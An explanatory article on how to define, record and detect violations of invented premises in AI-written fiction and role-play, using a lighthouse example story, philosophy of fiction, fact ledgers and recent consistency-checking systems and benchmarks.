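# Measuring whether AI-written fiction and role-play keep to their own invented facts

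## What an invented premise is and what counts as breaking it

An invented premise is a fact that is true in a story only because the text, the prompt or a player established it. Story consistency is the degree to which a piece of fiction keeps to such facts. Novelists and film crews have long worried about it, and people who build AI systems now do too, because language models write stories of many thousands of words, run text adventures and play characters in conversation. Measuring consistency means finding and counting the later passages that break such premises.

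In a short example story, Ines keeps a lighthouse on an island. A supply boat comes every ninth day, starting on day 1. The lamp room has a single brass key, which Ines carries. Her brother Tomas believes that their mother is dead, but Ines knows she is alive. Iron floats in this world. Later in the story, Ines drops the key into the sea, then unlocks the lamp room with it. The boat arrives on day 20. Tomas writes to their mother and waits for her answer, though nobody has told him she is alive. An iron anchor sinks. Ines tells a visitor that she has no brother.

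The key, the boat, the letter and the anchor are violations, but the lie is not. A program that only looked for sentences that disagree would probably flag the lie and miss the others, since "Ines has a brother" and "I have no brother" are the most direct contradiction in the story, while dropping a key and unlocking a door look compatible. Catching the boat error takes arithmetic (it is due on days 1, 10, 19 and 28), and the sinking anchor looks wrong only to someone who remembers that iron floats here. So a checker needs a definition of a violation before it can count any.

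The way language models generate text explains why they make such mistakes. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. Its context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a prediction can depend on. An early premise may be tens of thousands of tokens before the sentence that must be consistent with it, or outside the window altogether, and the basic procedure includes no separate list of what is true so far.

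### Agreement with the story, with a source and with the world

A sentence can agree or disagree with the rest of its own text, with a source document, or with the real world. People often call all three "accuracy", but a sentence can agree with one and contradict another. The sinking anchor agrees with the real world and contradicts the story. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025), a paper on detecting plot holes, gives an example of the reverse. In the film *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing at Lake Wissota, a man-made lake that dates from 1917, five years after the ship sank. His remark contradicts the real world but nothing else in the film.

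A summary can contradict itself even when every event it includes is faithful to the source. In one fairy tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so it has the dragon chasing the prince while still asleep.

A story is consistent when its text agrees with itself. The prompt counts as part of that text, so if a user asks for a world where iron floats, that is as much a premise as anything the narrator adds later. But the real world still matters, because readers use it to fill in everything the author didn't write down.

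### What is true in a story beyond its sentences

Readers of the lighthouse story rightly assume that brass sinks, although no sentence in it states this. In *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, the narratologist Marie-Laure Ryan borrows a test for such assumptions from the philosopher John Woods, which is whether you would win a bet on them. You would lose a bet that Emma Bovary was faithful to her husband, but you would win a bet that she was dissatisfied with her life as a country doctor's wife, even though that statement appears nowhere in Flaubert's text.

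The philosopher David Lewis gives the classic account of what is true in a story in *Truth in fiction* (1978). He reads a claim about a story as if it began with "in the fiction f". He then considers the possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which someone tells this same story as known fact. The claim is true in the fiction if some such world where it holds is closer to our own world than any such world where it fails. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) says it is true in the Holmes stories that Holmes had a liver, though Conan Doyle never mentions it. Whether the liver was of average size is indeterminate.

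Measuring closeness from the actual world, however, makes too much true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then that is true in the Holmes stories as well. Worse, Holmes solves "The Speckled Band" by working out that a snake climbed down a bell-rope. If the snake is the species that many readers take it to be, it cannot climb ropes and Holmes got the case wrong, but nobody reads the story that way. Lewis therefore offered another version, which measures closeness from the beliefs that more or less everyone in the author's community holds and expects others to hold. Under this version Holmes is right, but it is also true in any Victorian novel that doesn't mention religion that God exists, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

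The shared-belief version still seems the better choice for a checker. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lady in nineteenth-century London who pulls out an iPhone to send a text message. Every reader knows that is wrong, whereas hardly anyone knows when Lake Wissota was formed. It is less clear whose beliefs should count when a model wrote the story, since a model has no community of origin in Lewis's sense. The practical substitute is the beliefs of an ordinary present-day reader.

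Ryan calls the working rule the principle of minimal departure. According to the entry *Possible Worlds* in the *Living Handbook of Narratology*, readers imagine a fictional world as the closest possible to the actual one and make only the changes that the text mandates. A winged horse is like a real horse in every respect except the wings. On the lighthouse island, where iron floats, brass therefore still sinks. If the key had been iron rather than brass, Ines might have scooped it off the surface with a net, and unlocking the lamp room afterwards would be much easier to excuse.

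The rule of minimal departure has limits. Zombies in a zombie story stumble rather than run, even if the author never says so, but readers take this from the genre, since there are no real zombies to base it on. The philosopher Kendall Walton, who formulated a closely related principle, concluded that such principles are rules of thumb and that no single one governs how readers fill in a story. *There is no such thing as pure fiction* (Mikkonen, 2011) reconsiders minimal departure using novels whose worlds are ontologically fluid. In such novels, a checker has little settled background to compare a sentence against.

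Stories leave some facts unstated. For example, we never learn how many children Lady Macbeth had. Some theorists hold that there is therefore no such number, while Ryan replies that an immersed reader treats the number as missing information about a complete person. On either view, leaving a fact out is not a contradiction. If nobody has mentioned the colour of Ines's eyes, the first mention sets the premise, and only a later mention can break it.

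### Stories that contradict themselves

Dr. Watson has one war wound, which is in his shoulder in some of the Holmes stories and in his leg in others. No possible world contains such a man, so on Lewis's account there is no world in which someone tells the stories as known fact. Every claim about the stories is then vacuously true, including the claim that Watson is a Martian. The account therefore needs revising to handle stories that contradict themselves.

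In 1978 Lewis proposed taking all the minimally corrected, consistent versions of the stories and counting as true whatever holds in every one of them. It is then true in the stories that Watson has a wound, but neither that it is in his shoulder nor that it is in his leg. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis came to think that this method discards too much of what the text explicitly says. He now preferred to count as true whatever holds in at least one consistent fragment, which makes it true that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that it is in both. The drawback is that a claim combining two truths of the story may not itself be true.

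In *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (2019), Christopher Badura and Francesco Berto add impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones, so that a contradiction can hold in a world without every other claim holding there too. They model a reader as someone who revises beliefs within the make-believe while reading the text. Philosophers still disagree about whether impossible worlds are acceptable. A checker doesn't have to settle that dispute, but like Lewis and his successors, it needs a way to keep both contradictory passages, mark them as a pair, and read the rest of the story normally.

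### A formal definition

Sclar and colleagues turn this into something one can apply. Let F be the set of propositions that are true in a story f, and let φₑ be one of them. Then φₑ is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F \ {φₑ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

A proposition counts as a break if the story's other propositions imply its negation. "The anchor sank" counts because the other propositions include "iron floats" and "the anchor is iron", which together imply that the anchor did not sink. The boat example counts too, if we read "every ninth day" as "every ninth day and on no other day".

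The plain definition fails for the brass key example. Without the sentence "Ines unlocked the room with the key", we know only that the room has one key and that Ines dropped it into the sea. These facts do not imply that she could not have used the key afterwards, because we aren't told what happens to brass in water. Under the plain definition, the story therefore has no error here, which is clearly wrong.

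For such cases Sclar and colleagues extend the definition to what a reader, or a community of readers, believes:

isTrue(f, F \ {φₑ}) ∧ isTrue(f, TF(F \ {φₑ})) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

TF uses Lewis's test to select which of the reader's beliefs carry over into the story. A belief p passes if the nearest world containing both the story and p is closer to the world as the reader believes it to be than the nearest world containing the story and not p. (They call their measure a similarity, but the inequality they print only makes sense if smaller numbers mean closer.) "Brass sinks" passes, and so does "a key on the sea floor stays there unless someone fetches it". "Iron sinks" fails because the story rules it out, so what readers know about real anchors doesn't carry over to the anchor in the story. With the passing beliefs added, the key counts as an error. The inference still assumes that nobody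 fetched the key between chapters. That is a sensible default but not a deduction, so the arrow in the formula suggests a stricter inference than a human or automatic checker will actually make.

The definition has two other gaps. First, it ignores order. If "iron floats" is set aside, the sinking anchor contradicts it, so the premise counts as a violation just as much as the anchor does. Li and colleagues settle this by convention, treating the earlier passage as the ground truth for the later one. Second, the definition fails when a story contains more than one contradiction. The lighthouse story has four, so it is still inconsistent after the anchor is set aside, and in classical logic an inconsistent set of statements implies everything, including that Ines keeps no lighthouse. This is the same problem as with Watson, and the solution is also the same, to reason from small consistent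 pieces.

In practice both groups do roughly that. Sclar and colleagues told their human readers to report an error only if they could find both the sentences containing it and the earlier sentences it contradicts, and Li and colleagues have their checker quote the conflicting passages. A usable definition of a contradiction is therefore a later passage that cannot be true in the story if the earlier premises are true, and that nothing in the story explains.

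### Kinds of violation

Li and colleagues sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes for ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The examples below apply these categories to the lighthouse story. Except for the boat, the letter, the key and the anchor, the examples are added to the story only for illustration.

| Category | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
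| Timeline and plot logic | Absolute time contradictions | The boat, due on day 19, arrives on day 20 |
| | Duration contradictions | The same crossing takes two hours, then two days |
| | Simultaneity contradictions | The key is on the sea floor and in Ines's hand |
| | Causeless effects | Tomas reads Morse code without ever having learned it |
| | Causal logic violations | The lamp burns on after the last of the oil |
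| | Abandoned plot elements | A stranger leaves a sealed box, and it never comes up again |
| Characterization | Memory contradictions | Ines forgets a boatman she has known for years |
| | Knowledge contradictions | Tomas expects a letter from a mother he believes dead |
| | Skill fluctuations | Tomas cannot swim on day 3 and swims to the mainland on day 5 |
| | Forgotten abilities | Ines can signal ships with the lamp but never tries when she needs help |
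| World-building and setting | Core rules violations | The iron anchor sinks |
| | Social norms violations | Neglecting the lamp means prison, yet Tomas neglects it and nobody reacts |
| | Geographical contradictions | The tower stands on the north cliff, then on the south |
| Factual and detail consistency | Appearance mismatches | Ines's grey eyes turn brown |
| | Nomenclature confusions | Anders the boatman becomes Henrik |
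| | Quantitative mismatches | The tower has 112 steps, then 90 |
| Narrative and style | Perspective confusions | "I" becomes "she" in the middle of a paragraph |
| | Tone inconsistencies | A pratfall interrupts a drowning |
| | Style shifts | Plain prose turns ornate for no reason |

The key was hard to classify because no subtype covers who possesses what. It went under simultaneity, whose description includes objects in several locations at once, but it would fit equally well under causal logic. Totals per subtype will depend somewhat on such choices.

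The taxonomy also includes faults that the definition doesn't cover. A shift from "I" to "she" is bad writing, but it need not contradict anything in the story. Never returning to the sealed box need not either, and Ines may have some reason for not using the lamp. These are faults, but a measure of whether a model keeps to its invented premises should count them separately. Li and colleagues found that style errors hardly correlate with the other categories, which supports keeping them apart. Sclar and colleagues use a narrower definition. They count out-of-character behaviour and impossible events as continuity errors, because both contradict an established trait or setting, but they exclude unresolved storylines.

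### Hard cases

When Ines tells the visitor that she has no brother, the story gains one fact, that she said so. The rule for lies is to record speech as speech, and to treat its content as a premise only where the narration confirms it or nothing gives a reason to doubt it. Models can get this wrong. In a Norwegian tale that Sclar and colleagues used, a troll asks Halvor whether he still has his big cat, which is really a white bear that belonged to a passing traveller. Halvor bluffs that she is at home under the stove with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, reported this as an inconsistency about who owned the bear, even with a second pass to verify its findings. The instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for their judge model, a language model prompted to assess another model's text, have a similar weakness. One sample "memory contradiction" is a character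 who claims never to have seen a woman he or she evidently knows. Without the surrounding scene, that could just as well be a lie.

Narrators can also lie. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything, and within the song's fiction Dave is lying. Ryan, following the theorist Lubomír Doležel, makes a workable distinction between impersonal third-person narrators and first-person narrators. An impersonal narrator has no personality and therefore no motive to distort, so its statements settle what is true in the story. A first-person narrator lacks that authority. A checker can accept a first-person narrator's statements as premises until the story gives grounds for distrust. The contradiction itself can't count as those grounds, because then any error by a model could be excused as deliberate unreliable narration.

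With delayed revelations, the main issue is when to judge an apparent contradiction. Suppose the last chapter reveals that Ines had hung a fishing net under the ledge where she dropped the key. A checker that had already called the key an error in chapter four would be wrong. It should wait until the end of a finished story before judging, and mark the conflict as open if a game is still under way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a surprise ending or deliberately withheld information from an error.

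Sometimes a story never explains an apparent contradiction and doesn't need to. Sclar and colleagues distinguish an in-story explanation (the dark-haired woman was wearing a wig) from a logical one that the reader supplies (the man no longer has his coat on because he took it off). Their instructions go further and excuse anything that a reader can explain without contradicting the narrative. Taken literally, that would excuse the brass key's return from the bottom of the sea, since a diver might have brought it up. A stricter rule would allow only explanations so ordinary that no author would bother to mention them. This would excuse the missing coat but not the key, because an author would mention its recovery.

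A story with magic breaks a premise when it violates its own laws, including those its genre supplies. If iron floats in a story, an anchor that sinks breaks the premise. Some cases are debatable. In one tale, a talking dog named Kulloo dies and is buried by his master, then later appears in court to save his master's life. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this an error, which Sclar and colleagues attributed to a failure to understand genre conventions. They are probably right, but a dog's ability to talk does not by itself establish that dead dogs can return. The main reason to accept Kulloo's return is that he promised before his death to save his master once more.

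A state change is an event that makes an earlier fact stop being true without contradicting it. If Ines carries the key and then drops it, each fact is true at its own time. So a checker should compare two facts only if they hold over the same stretch of story time, and should first look for an event in between that ended the earlier one. It also has to get the times right. In "Sleeping Beauty", a countryman tells the prince that about fifty years ago he heard of the princess from his father, who had heard of her from the grandfather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated this as contradicting her hundred years' sleep, as though she had fallen asleep when the countryman first heard of her.

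Authors and players also change their minds. If the rules allow it and a player announces halfway through a game that the lamp room had two keys all along, the new premise applies from that turn on, and a checker should judge earlier passages by the old one. Lewis believed that Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* silently changes its conception of time travel part way through. A checker should count such a change as one break and hold the remaining chapters to the new conception. A few stories contradict themselves on purpose. In Graham Priest's "Sylvan's Box", the invented premise is that a box is both empty and not empty, so a checker should object only if the box later turned out to be merely empty.

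## Recording a story's facts as they change

A checker needs a record of when each fact held to tell a contradiction from a change in the story. A fact ledger lists each fact with the passage that established it and the span of time for which it holds. In recent systems, a language model updates the ledger, usually after each scene or chapter.

### Building a ledger step by step

The first step is to split the text into events. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a memory system for models that write fiction. Its instructions tell the extracting model to identify what has changed after an event, and to treat a run of actions with one outcome as one event. If Ines leans over the rail, fumbles and drops the key, the ledger gets a single entry for the loss.

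The model then lists the people, places and objects in each event, with their attributes, such as the key's material and who holds it. It also has to work out which words refer to whom (coreference resolution), since "she", "the keeper" and "my sister" may all mean Ines. NarraWorld resolves these references first, so that new facts go to the right person's record, and it leaves an identity open if the text does.

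Each fact also needs a record of when it starts and stops being true, and a quotation from the story so that someone can check it later. When an event changes a fact, the ledger closes the old entry, opens a new one and keeps both. Finally, the ledger records who knows the fact and how they learned it. NarraWorld sensibly instructs the model to note that a character is unaware of something only if the passage establishes it, because a missing mention is not evidence of ignorance.

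Here is part of a ledger for the lighthouse story, with days and wording added for the example.

| Fact | Source | Holds from | Holds until | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp room has one key | "its only key" | Day 1 | Open | Ines, Tomas |
| Ines carries the key | "She wore the brass key on a cord" | Day 1 | Day 5 | Ines, Tomas |
| The key is on the sea floor | "The key slipped into the sea" (inferred: brass sinks) | Day 5 | Open | Ines |
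| The boat comes every ninth day and on no other | "The boat came every ninth day" | Day 1 | Open | Ines, Tomas |
| Their mother is alive | "Ines had her letters still" | Before day 1 | Open | Ines |
| Tomas believes their mother is dead | "Tomas lit a candle for her each winter" | Before day 1 | Open | Ines, Tomas |
| Iron floats | "Iron floats in these waters" | Always | Open | Everyone |
| Ines told a visitor she has no brother | "'I have no brother,' she said" | Day 12 | Open | Ines, the visitor |

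When Ines drops the key into the sea on day 5, the second entry closes and the third opens. When she unlocks the lamp room on day 8, the checker flags a contradiction because the only key is still on the sea floor. Tomas didn't see her drop the key, so he can ask her for it on day 6 without contradicting anything.

The ledger needs a different kind of entry for the boat. It has to store the arrival rule itself, because the story gives the rule once and never repeats the dates. The boat arrives on day *d* only if *d* = 1 + 9*k* for some whole number *k* ≥ 0, which gives days 1, 10, 19, 28 and so on. An arrival on day 20 would break the rule, because *k* would have to be 19/9. A ledger that recorded only past arrivals would have nothing to compare day 20 with.

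Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTRACK*, give the most explicit account of how the time spans work. They split each event into pre-facts, which must be true before it, and post-facts, which are true after it. For an event that lasts from *l* to *r*, a pre-fact holds by default over (−∞, *l*] and a post-fact over [*r*, ∞). A later post-fact that conflicts with an earlier one cuts the earlier one short. Suppose a later event has a pre-fact with the interval (*l*₁, *r*₁], and an earlier event has a conflicting post-fact with the interval [*l*₂, *r*₂). The system reports a contradiction if

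*l*₁ ≤ *l*₂ ≤ *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂

Dropping the key on day 5 has the post-fact "the key is on the sea floor", which holds over [5, ∞). Unlocking the room on day 8 has the pre-fact "Ines has the key", which holds over (−∞, 8]. These facts conflict, and −∞ ≤ 5 ≤ 8 ≤ ∞, so the story contradicts itself. If a diver returns the key on day 7, the first interval shrinks to [5, 7). The last inequality becomes 8 ≤ 7, which is false, so the contradiction disappears.

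### From recipes to novels

Researchers tracked the states of entities long before models could write long stories. According to Li and Huang's *Understand the Dynamic World* (2023), most early systems read texts about procedures and processes and followed a few predefined attributes, such as an object's location or whether it still existed. The OpenPI dataset removed the fixed list of attributes. Given an action, a model had to complete the template "[attribute] of [entity] was [state] before and [state] afterwards" for everything that changed. For cutting celery into sticks, the expected answers include a knife that was clean before and dirty afterwards, although the instruction doesn't mention a knife. Language models of the time missed many of these implied entities, so Li and Huang supplied related concepts from a general knowledge database.

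A record of a novel's facts also has to cover characters' beliefs, laws of nature that differ from ours, and changes that take chapters. *Living the Novel* (2025) turns a novel into a graph of its characters, events and world rules, anchored to points in story time. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) extracts the states of characters and places scene by scene from 57 books and uses later scenes as evidence that a state has changed. For example, if an idle student resolves to do better after a failure, the record changes only if a later scene shows sustained effort. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) poses multiple-choice questions about an entity's state at a given point in a novel. Human annotators marked the evidence for each change, so such questions could also be used to check a record.

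### Choosing a format

The same facts can go into a ledger in several forms.

| Format | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text facts | Almost anything a sentence can express | Conflicts between facts in very different words; details that a rewrite drops |
| Entity-attribute-value table | Changes of holder, place or eye colour | Rules, and facts that involve several people |
| Knowledge graph (entities joined by labelled relations) | Chains across chapters, such as who told whom | Any relation the extractor didn't record |
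| JSON world state (structured text with named fields) | Updates that break the format or the rules | Details without a field; past states, unless a log keeps them |
| Formal logic | Consequences nobody wrote down, such as the boat's dates | Vague or ambiguous statements; errors in translating prose |

Free text is the simplest record to keep but the easiest to corrupt. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that when a model rewrites a summary after every chapter, it can silently change exact facts and lose details that seemed minor. They instead use a JSON state that records past events, each character's current condition, and plot promises not yet fulfilled. Each update replaces a character's whole entry, so the writing model has to search the earlier text to find where a key was three chapters ago.

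In stories of about 10,000 words, the JSON state had no consistent advantage over a summary. It reduced errors per 10,000 words from 6.0 to 4.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but with GPT-5.6 Luna the summary did slightly better, at 4.6 against 4.9. Wan and Chen found the benefit of the JSON state in longer stories, up to 100,000 words.

Graphs do well on questions that need evidence from several chapters. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative World Model*, built one for fiction, with separate fields for who knows what, when an event happened and when the story reveals it. On 176 of these multi-chapter questions, a model reading evidence from their graph was right 90% of the time, compared with 57% for Graphiti, a general-purpose graph that also records when facts were true, and 18% for a search over passages. But when they gave the model their current records without a search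 tailored to the question, it was right only 36% of the time, so a checker needs a good way to find the relevant entries as well as correct records.

Graphs can also take a lot of computation, though it is hard to say how much. Wan and Chen report that DOME, a story writer with a graph memory, makes thousands of memory calls for a 10,000-word story. In the ConWriter experiments described below, DOME's reported total was about 16 to 32 calls for somewhat longer stories, so the two groups probably counted different things.

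Formal logic is the oldest of these approaches. Lyu and colleagues relate their pre-facts and post-facts to STRIPS, a 1971 planning system that gave each action preconditions and effects. They relate their overlap test to James Allen's 1983 algebra of time intervals. They take the structure from logic but keep the facts as English sentences. This seems a reasonable compromise, since translating a whole novel into logic would introduce errors, but it requires a model to judge whether two sentences conflict.

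### Writing from a ledger

Some systems consult the ledger while they write. NarraWorld gives the writing model a selection of relevant entries before each new passage. On 200 stories from ConStory-Bench, this led to 0.19 detected errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.20 when the model saw the entire story so far and 1.35 when it saw only an outline, a summary and the latest passage. Human readers checked 12 stories from each condition and confirmed one error with the ledger and one with the full text. At about 9,000 words, the ledger was roughly as good as rereading the whole story, but it is still useful because its selections averaged only about 3,200 tokens and a longer story may not fit in the context window. Building the ledger took about 200 model calls per story.

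### ConWriter

ConWriter (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) goes further and does not continue until a scene agrees with the ledger. It works with an existing language model without extra training. Its static memory contains the premise, world rules, character attributes, style and instructions, which should never change. Its dynamic memory contains events, the states of people and things, their relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads. "Iron floats" would be in static memory and the whereabouts of the key in dynamic memory.

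Before each scene, ConWriter retrieves the relevant entries and derives three types of conditions: what must be true beforehand, what the scene must change, and what it must not do. For a scene in which Ines lights the lamp, a precondition is that she can get into the lamp room. If memory doesn't support that, the plan fails before the model drafts the scene. Otherwise, the model writes a draft, with hints about mistakes it tends to make, and ConWriter checks it against the three lists and broader categories such as timeline and characterization.

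A separate monitor estimates which sentences are risky. Where possible, it uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, and otherwise a rough proxy based on word variety and punctuation. A high risk score leads to more checking of that scene but doesn't trigger a repair by itself. When ConWriter finds a violation, the model rewrites only the offending sentences and the checks run again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the scene still fails, ConWriter rejects it and leaves the memory unchanged.

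Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 prompts, the first five from each of ConStory-Bench's four tasks, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The judge model was OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives detected errors per 10,000 words. "Direct" means that the model wrote the story without any such system.

| Base model | Direct, 3,000 | DOME, 3,000 | ConWriter, 3,000 | Direct, 12,000 | DOME, 12,000 | ConWriter, 12,000 |
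|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

These rates come from very few errors. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, Li, Yang and colleagues report a 79% reduction, but their averages correspond to one detected error in the 20 direct stories and one in the 20 ConWriter stories. The rate fell only because ConWriter's error was in a story that ran to about 14,000 words. The DeepSeek result at 12,000 words is much more convincing because the stories were nearly the same length with and without ConWriter, and the number of detected errors fell from about 16 to about 8.

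The absolute scores mean little outside this experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing directly scored 0.66 here but 6.2 in Wan and Chen's test, even though both used the same benchmark and broadly similar lengths.

When Li, Yang and colleagues removed the dynamic memory, DeepSeek's rate at 3,000 words rose from 0.13 to 0.75. It rose to 0.68 without the structured checks and to 0.55 without the risk monitor. With 20 stories per condition, the ranking of the three components could easily be chance, but the rate rose in every case, as expected.

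Because of its checking, ConWriter used about eight times as many tokens as direct writing with DeepSeek, and about thirteen times as many with GPT-5.4-nano, on five continuation prompts. With GPT-5, a stronger model, it completed the 3,000-word stories but did not reliably converge at 6,000 and 12,000 words. When repeatedly told to fix violations, GPT-5 either left them in or fixed them but missed the required length.

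The direct stories average fewer errors per 10,000 words at 12,000 words than at 3,000, even though a longer story has more facts to contradict. Part of the explanation is that the errors are divided by more words. The rate for Grok-4-Fast, which Li, Yang and colleagues tested only without ConWriter, fell from 1.39 to 0.41, but its total barely changed, with about 9 errors across the shorter stories and 10 across the longer ones. The scoring method also lowers the rate for longer stories. According to Wan and Chen, the benchmark's released code counts how many of the 19 error subtypes occur in a story, so a second error of the same subtype isn't counted. They also found that a judge reading a very long story misses many of its errors. For an early version of their own system, the measured rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about as much again between 50,000 and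 100,000.

### Orchestrated Reality

In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang, Li and Fang (2026) apply the same idea to games. They argue that in nearly all current AI role-play, the narrator's prose is the only record of the world. The world then lasts only as long as the conversation, and nothing checks the changes the model makes to it, so contradictions build up. The model also has to narrate, voice every character and enforce the rules from a single prompt. They attribute these problems to how people build the systems rather than to a limit of language models.

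In their design, the world is a set of JSON files, one for each town, character, quest and so on. Each turn has four stages. The system collects the files that bear on the player's action. The model then returns two things, a piece of narration and a list of proposed changes. For the lost key, a change might look like this:

```
{ "path": "brass_key.location", "op": "set",
  "value": "sea_floor", "actor": "ines" }
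```

Next, the system checks that each change fits the file format, that the actor has permission to make it, and that it obeys the game's rules. It saves and logs the valid changes, then computes a hash, a short code that identifies the exact state of the world. Anyone can later replay the log to see when a fact changed, which would help an evaluator audit a live game.

The argument is persuasive, but the evidence is thin so far. About five people tried the system over three months. Huang and colleagues also ran a pilot comparison, but the judge's scores varied too much for them to report an effect. They also acknowledge that the system checks the proposed changes but not the narration. A narrator could write that Ines unlocks the lamp room and propose no change to the key. The files would still be correct, but the player would have read a contradiction. Something similar happened in one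 24-turn session, where a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other because no field recorded which hand it was.

### How the ledger itself goes wrong

A ledger can omit what an event implies. Once the key is in the sea, Tomas can't get into the lamp room either. If the ledger records only that Ines has lost the key, a scene on day 7 in which Tomas trims the lamp will look consistent.

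A ledger of story facts can also mix up characters. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022), a thesis on tracking entities in long documents, counts "conflated entities", where a system merges two people, separately from a "divided entity", where it splits one person in two. If the ledger merges Ines with her mother, she will seem to be on the island and the mainland on the same day, and a consistency checker will raise a false alarm. If the ledger lists "Anders" and "the boatman" as two men, the checker will miss the contradiction when his red beard turns black.

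Lies do more damage, because if the extractor records Ines's lie as a fact and not just as something she said, every later scene with Tomas contradicts the ledger. NarraWorld's instructions guard against this and also cover what each character believes. In their example, a woman falsely tells a man that a broken lamp works. The ledger should record that the lamp is broken and that the man believes it works, but it should not assume the woman believes her own claim.

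Extraction errors are the hardest to spot because they look like the writer's errors. In one outline that Lyu and colleagues analysed, a pet owner laughs over old photographs with Whiskers and much later says a tearful goodbye. Their system never recorded that the laughter had ended, so it reported the later sadness as a contradiction. In another outline, it interpreted "connected" buildings as physically joined, when the text may have meant a looser link. With GPT-4 extracting the facts, the system flagged about 99 pairs of events per outline. Lyu and colleagues estimate that each outline contained three to five real contradictions and several dozen partial ones.

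Recording when facts hold helped very little in their test, though it ought to prevent many such false alarms. GPT-4 rated the flagged pairs from 1 to 5 for how inconsistent or redundant they were, and the average was 2.41 with time spans and 2.38 without. This is probably because a time span is accurate only if the model detects the event that ends it.

When a system writes from its ledger, a wrong entry can also spread into the story. ConWriter's repair step would change a correct sentence to match a mistaken record, and later scenes would build on the mistake. Before counting an error against the writer, a checker should use the source quotations to find both passages and confirm that the passages themselves conflict, not just their ledger entries.

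## Finding contradictions in a finished story

A detector is any procedure, human or automatic, that marks contradictions in a text. The simplest automatic detectors use natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Given "Ines carries the key", the classifier should label "Ines has the key" as entailment, "Ines has never held a key" as a contradiction and "Ines has a brother" as neutral.

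Researchers first used this method on invented facts in chatbot conversations. Dialogue NLI (2019) is a collection of labelled sentence pairs based on conversations in which people played assigned characters. DECODE (2021) tests whether a model can tell when the last line of a conversation contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. Zhang, Huang and colleagues studied stories in *Narrative Incoherence Detection* (2020). They replaced one sentence in each of many five-sentence narratives and trained models to find the replacement. They noticed that when two sentences contradict each other and both fit the rest of the story, either could be the wrong one.

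Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, tested whether the probability a language model assigns to a text can reveal incoherence without a classifier. GPT-2 assigned a shuffled five-sentence story a lower probability than the original 86% of the time. But when they shuffled only the earlier sentences and measured the probability of the unchanged last one, it was lower only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Low probability is a doubtful sign that a story has contradicted an invented premise anyway. If anchors float in the story, a sinking anchor is a contradiction, but a model trained on real-world text would tend to predict it.

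The main problem with comparing pairs of sentences is the number of pairs. A story of *n* sentences has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so one of 600 sentences (around 10,000 words) has 179,700. A classifier that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would raise about 180 false alarms. Even if it caught all four violations in the lighthouse story, an editor would have to read about 184 alarms to find them. A novel ten times as long has about 18 million pairs and would produce about 18,000 false alarms.

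Sentence pairs are also misleading out of context. "The door was locked" and "The door stood open" are consistent if the first describes Monday and the second Tuesday, but a classifier that sees only those two sentences would flag them as a contradiction. It could also miss a real error, such as Ines using the key she dropped.

### Cutting down the pairs

Most pairs aren't worth comparing because their sentences are about unrelated things, such as the supply boat and the colour of Ines's eyes. Retrieval filters out most of these pairs. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares each sentence only with its nearest neighbours. With 25 neighbours per sentence, it checks at most 15,000 pairs in the 600-sentence story, about 8% of the total.

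The best recent example is a detector for policy documents, which, like stories, have rules and exceptions scattered over many pages. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a local government's personnel policies, with 1,755 clauses and about 1.5 million possible pairs. A language model first adds a sentence to each clause stating what the clause covers and whom it applies to, since "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing. For a story, the added sentence could give the day and place and identify "she" as Ines.

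The model also writes an imaginary contradiction of each clause, and CLASH gives preference to real clauses that resemble it. This helps because a contradicting clause may use different words from the original. For "The boat comes every ninth day", the imaginary contradiction might be "The boat arrived a day late", which is closer than the original clause to a scene of Tomas waiting on the jetty on day 19.

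Taking the 25 best matches for each clause left about 31,000 pairs. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, screened these and kept 490 pairs that seemed plausible contradictions, including 92 of the 100 that Sami and colleagues had planted. The added context sentences helped much more in a university's regulations than in the local government's policies. They raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct clause among the top 20 matches from 74% to 98% in the regulations, but only from 80% to 81% in the policies.

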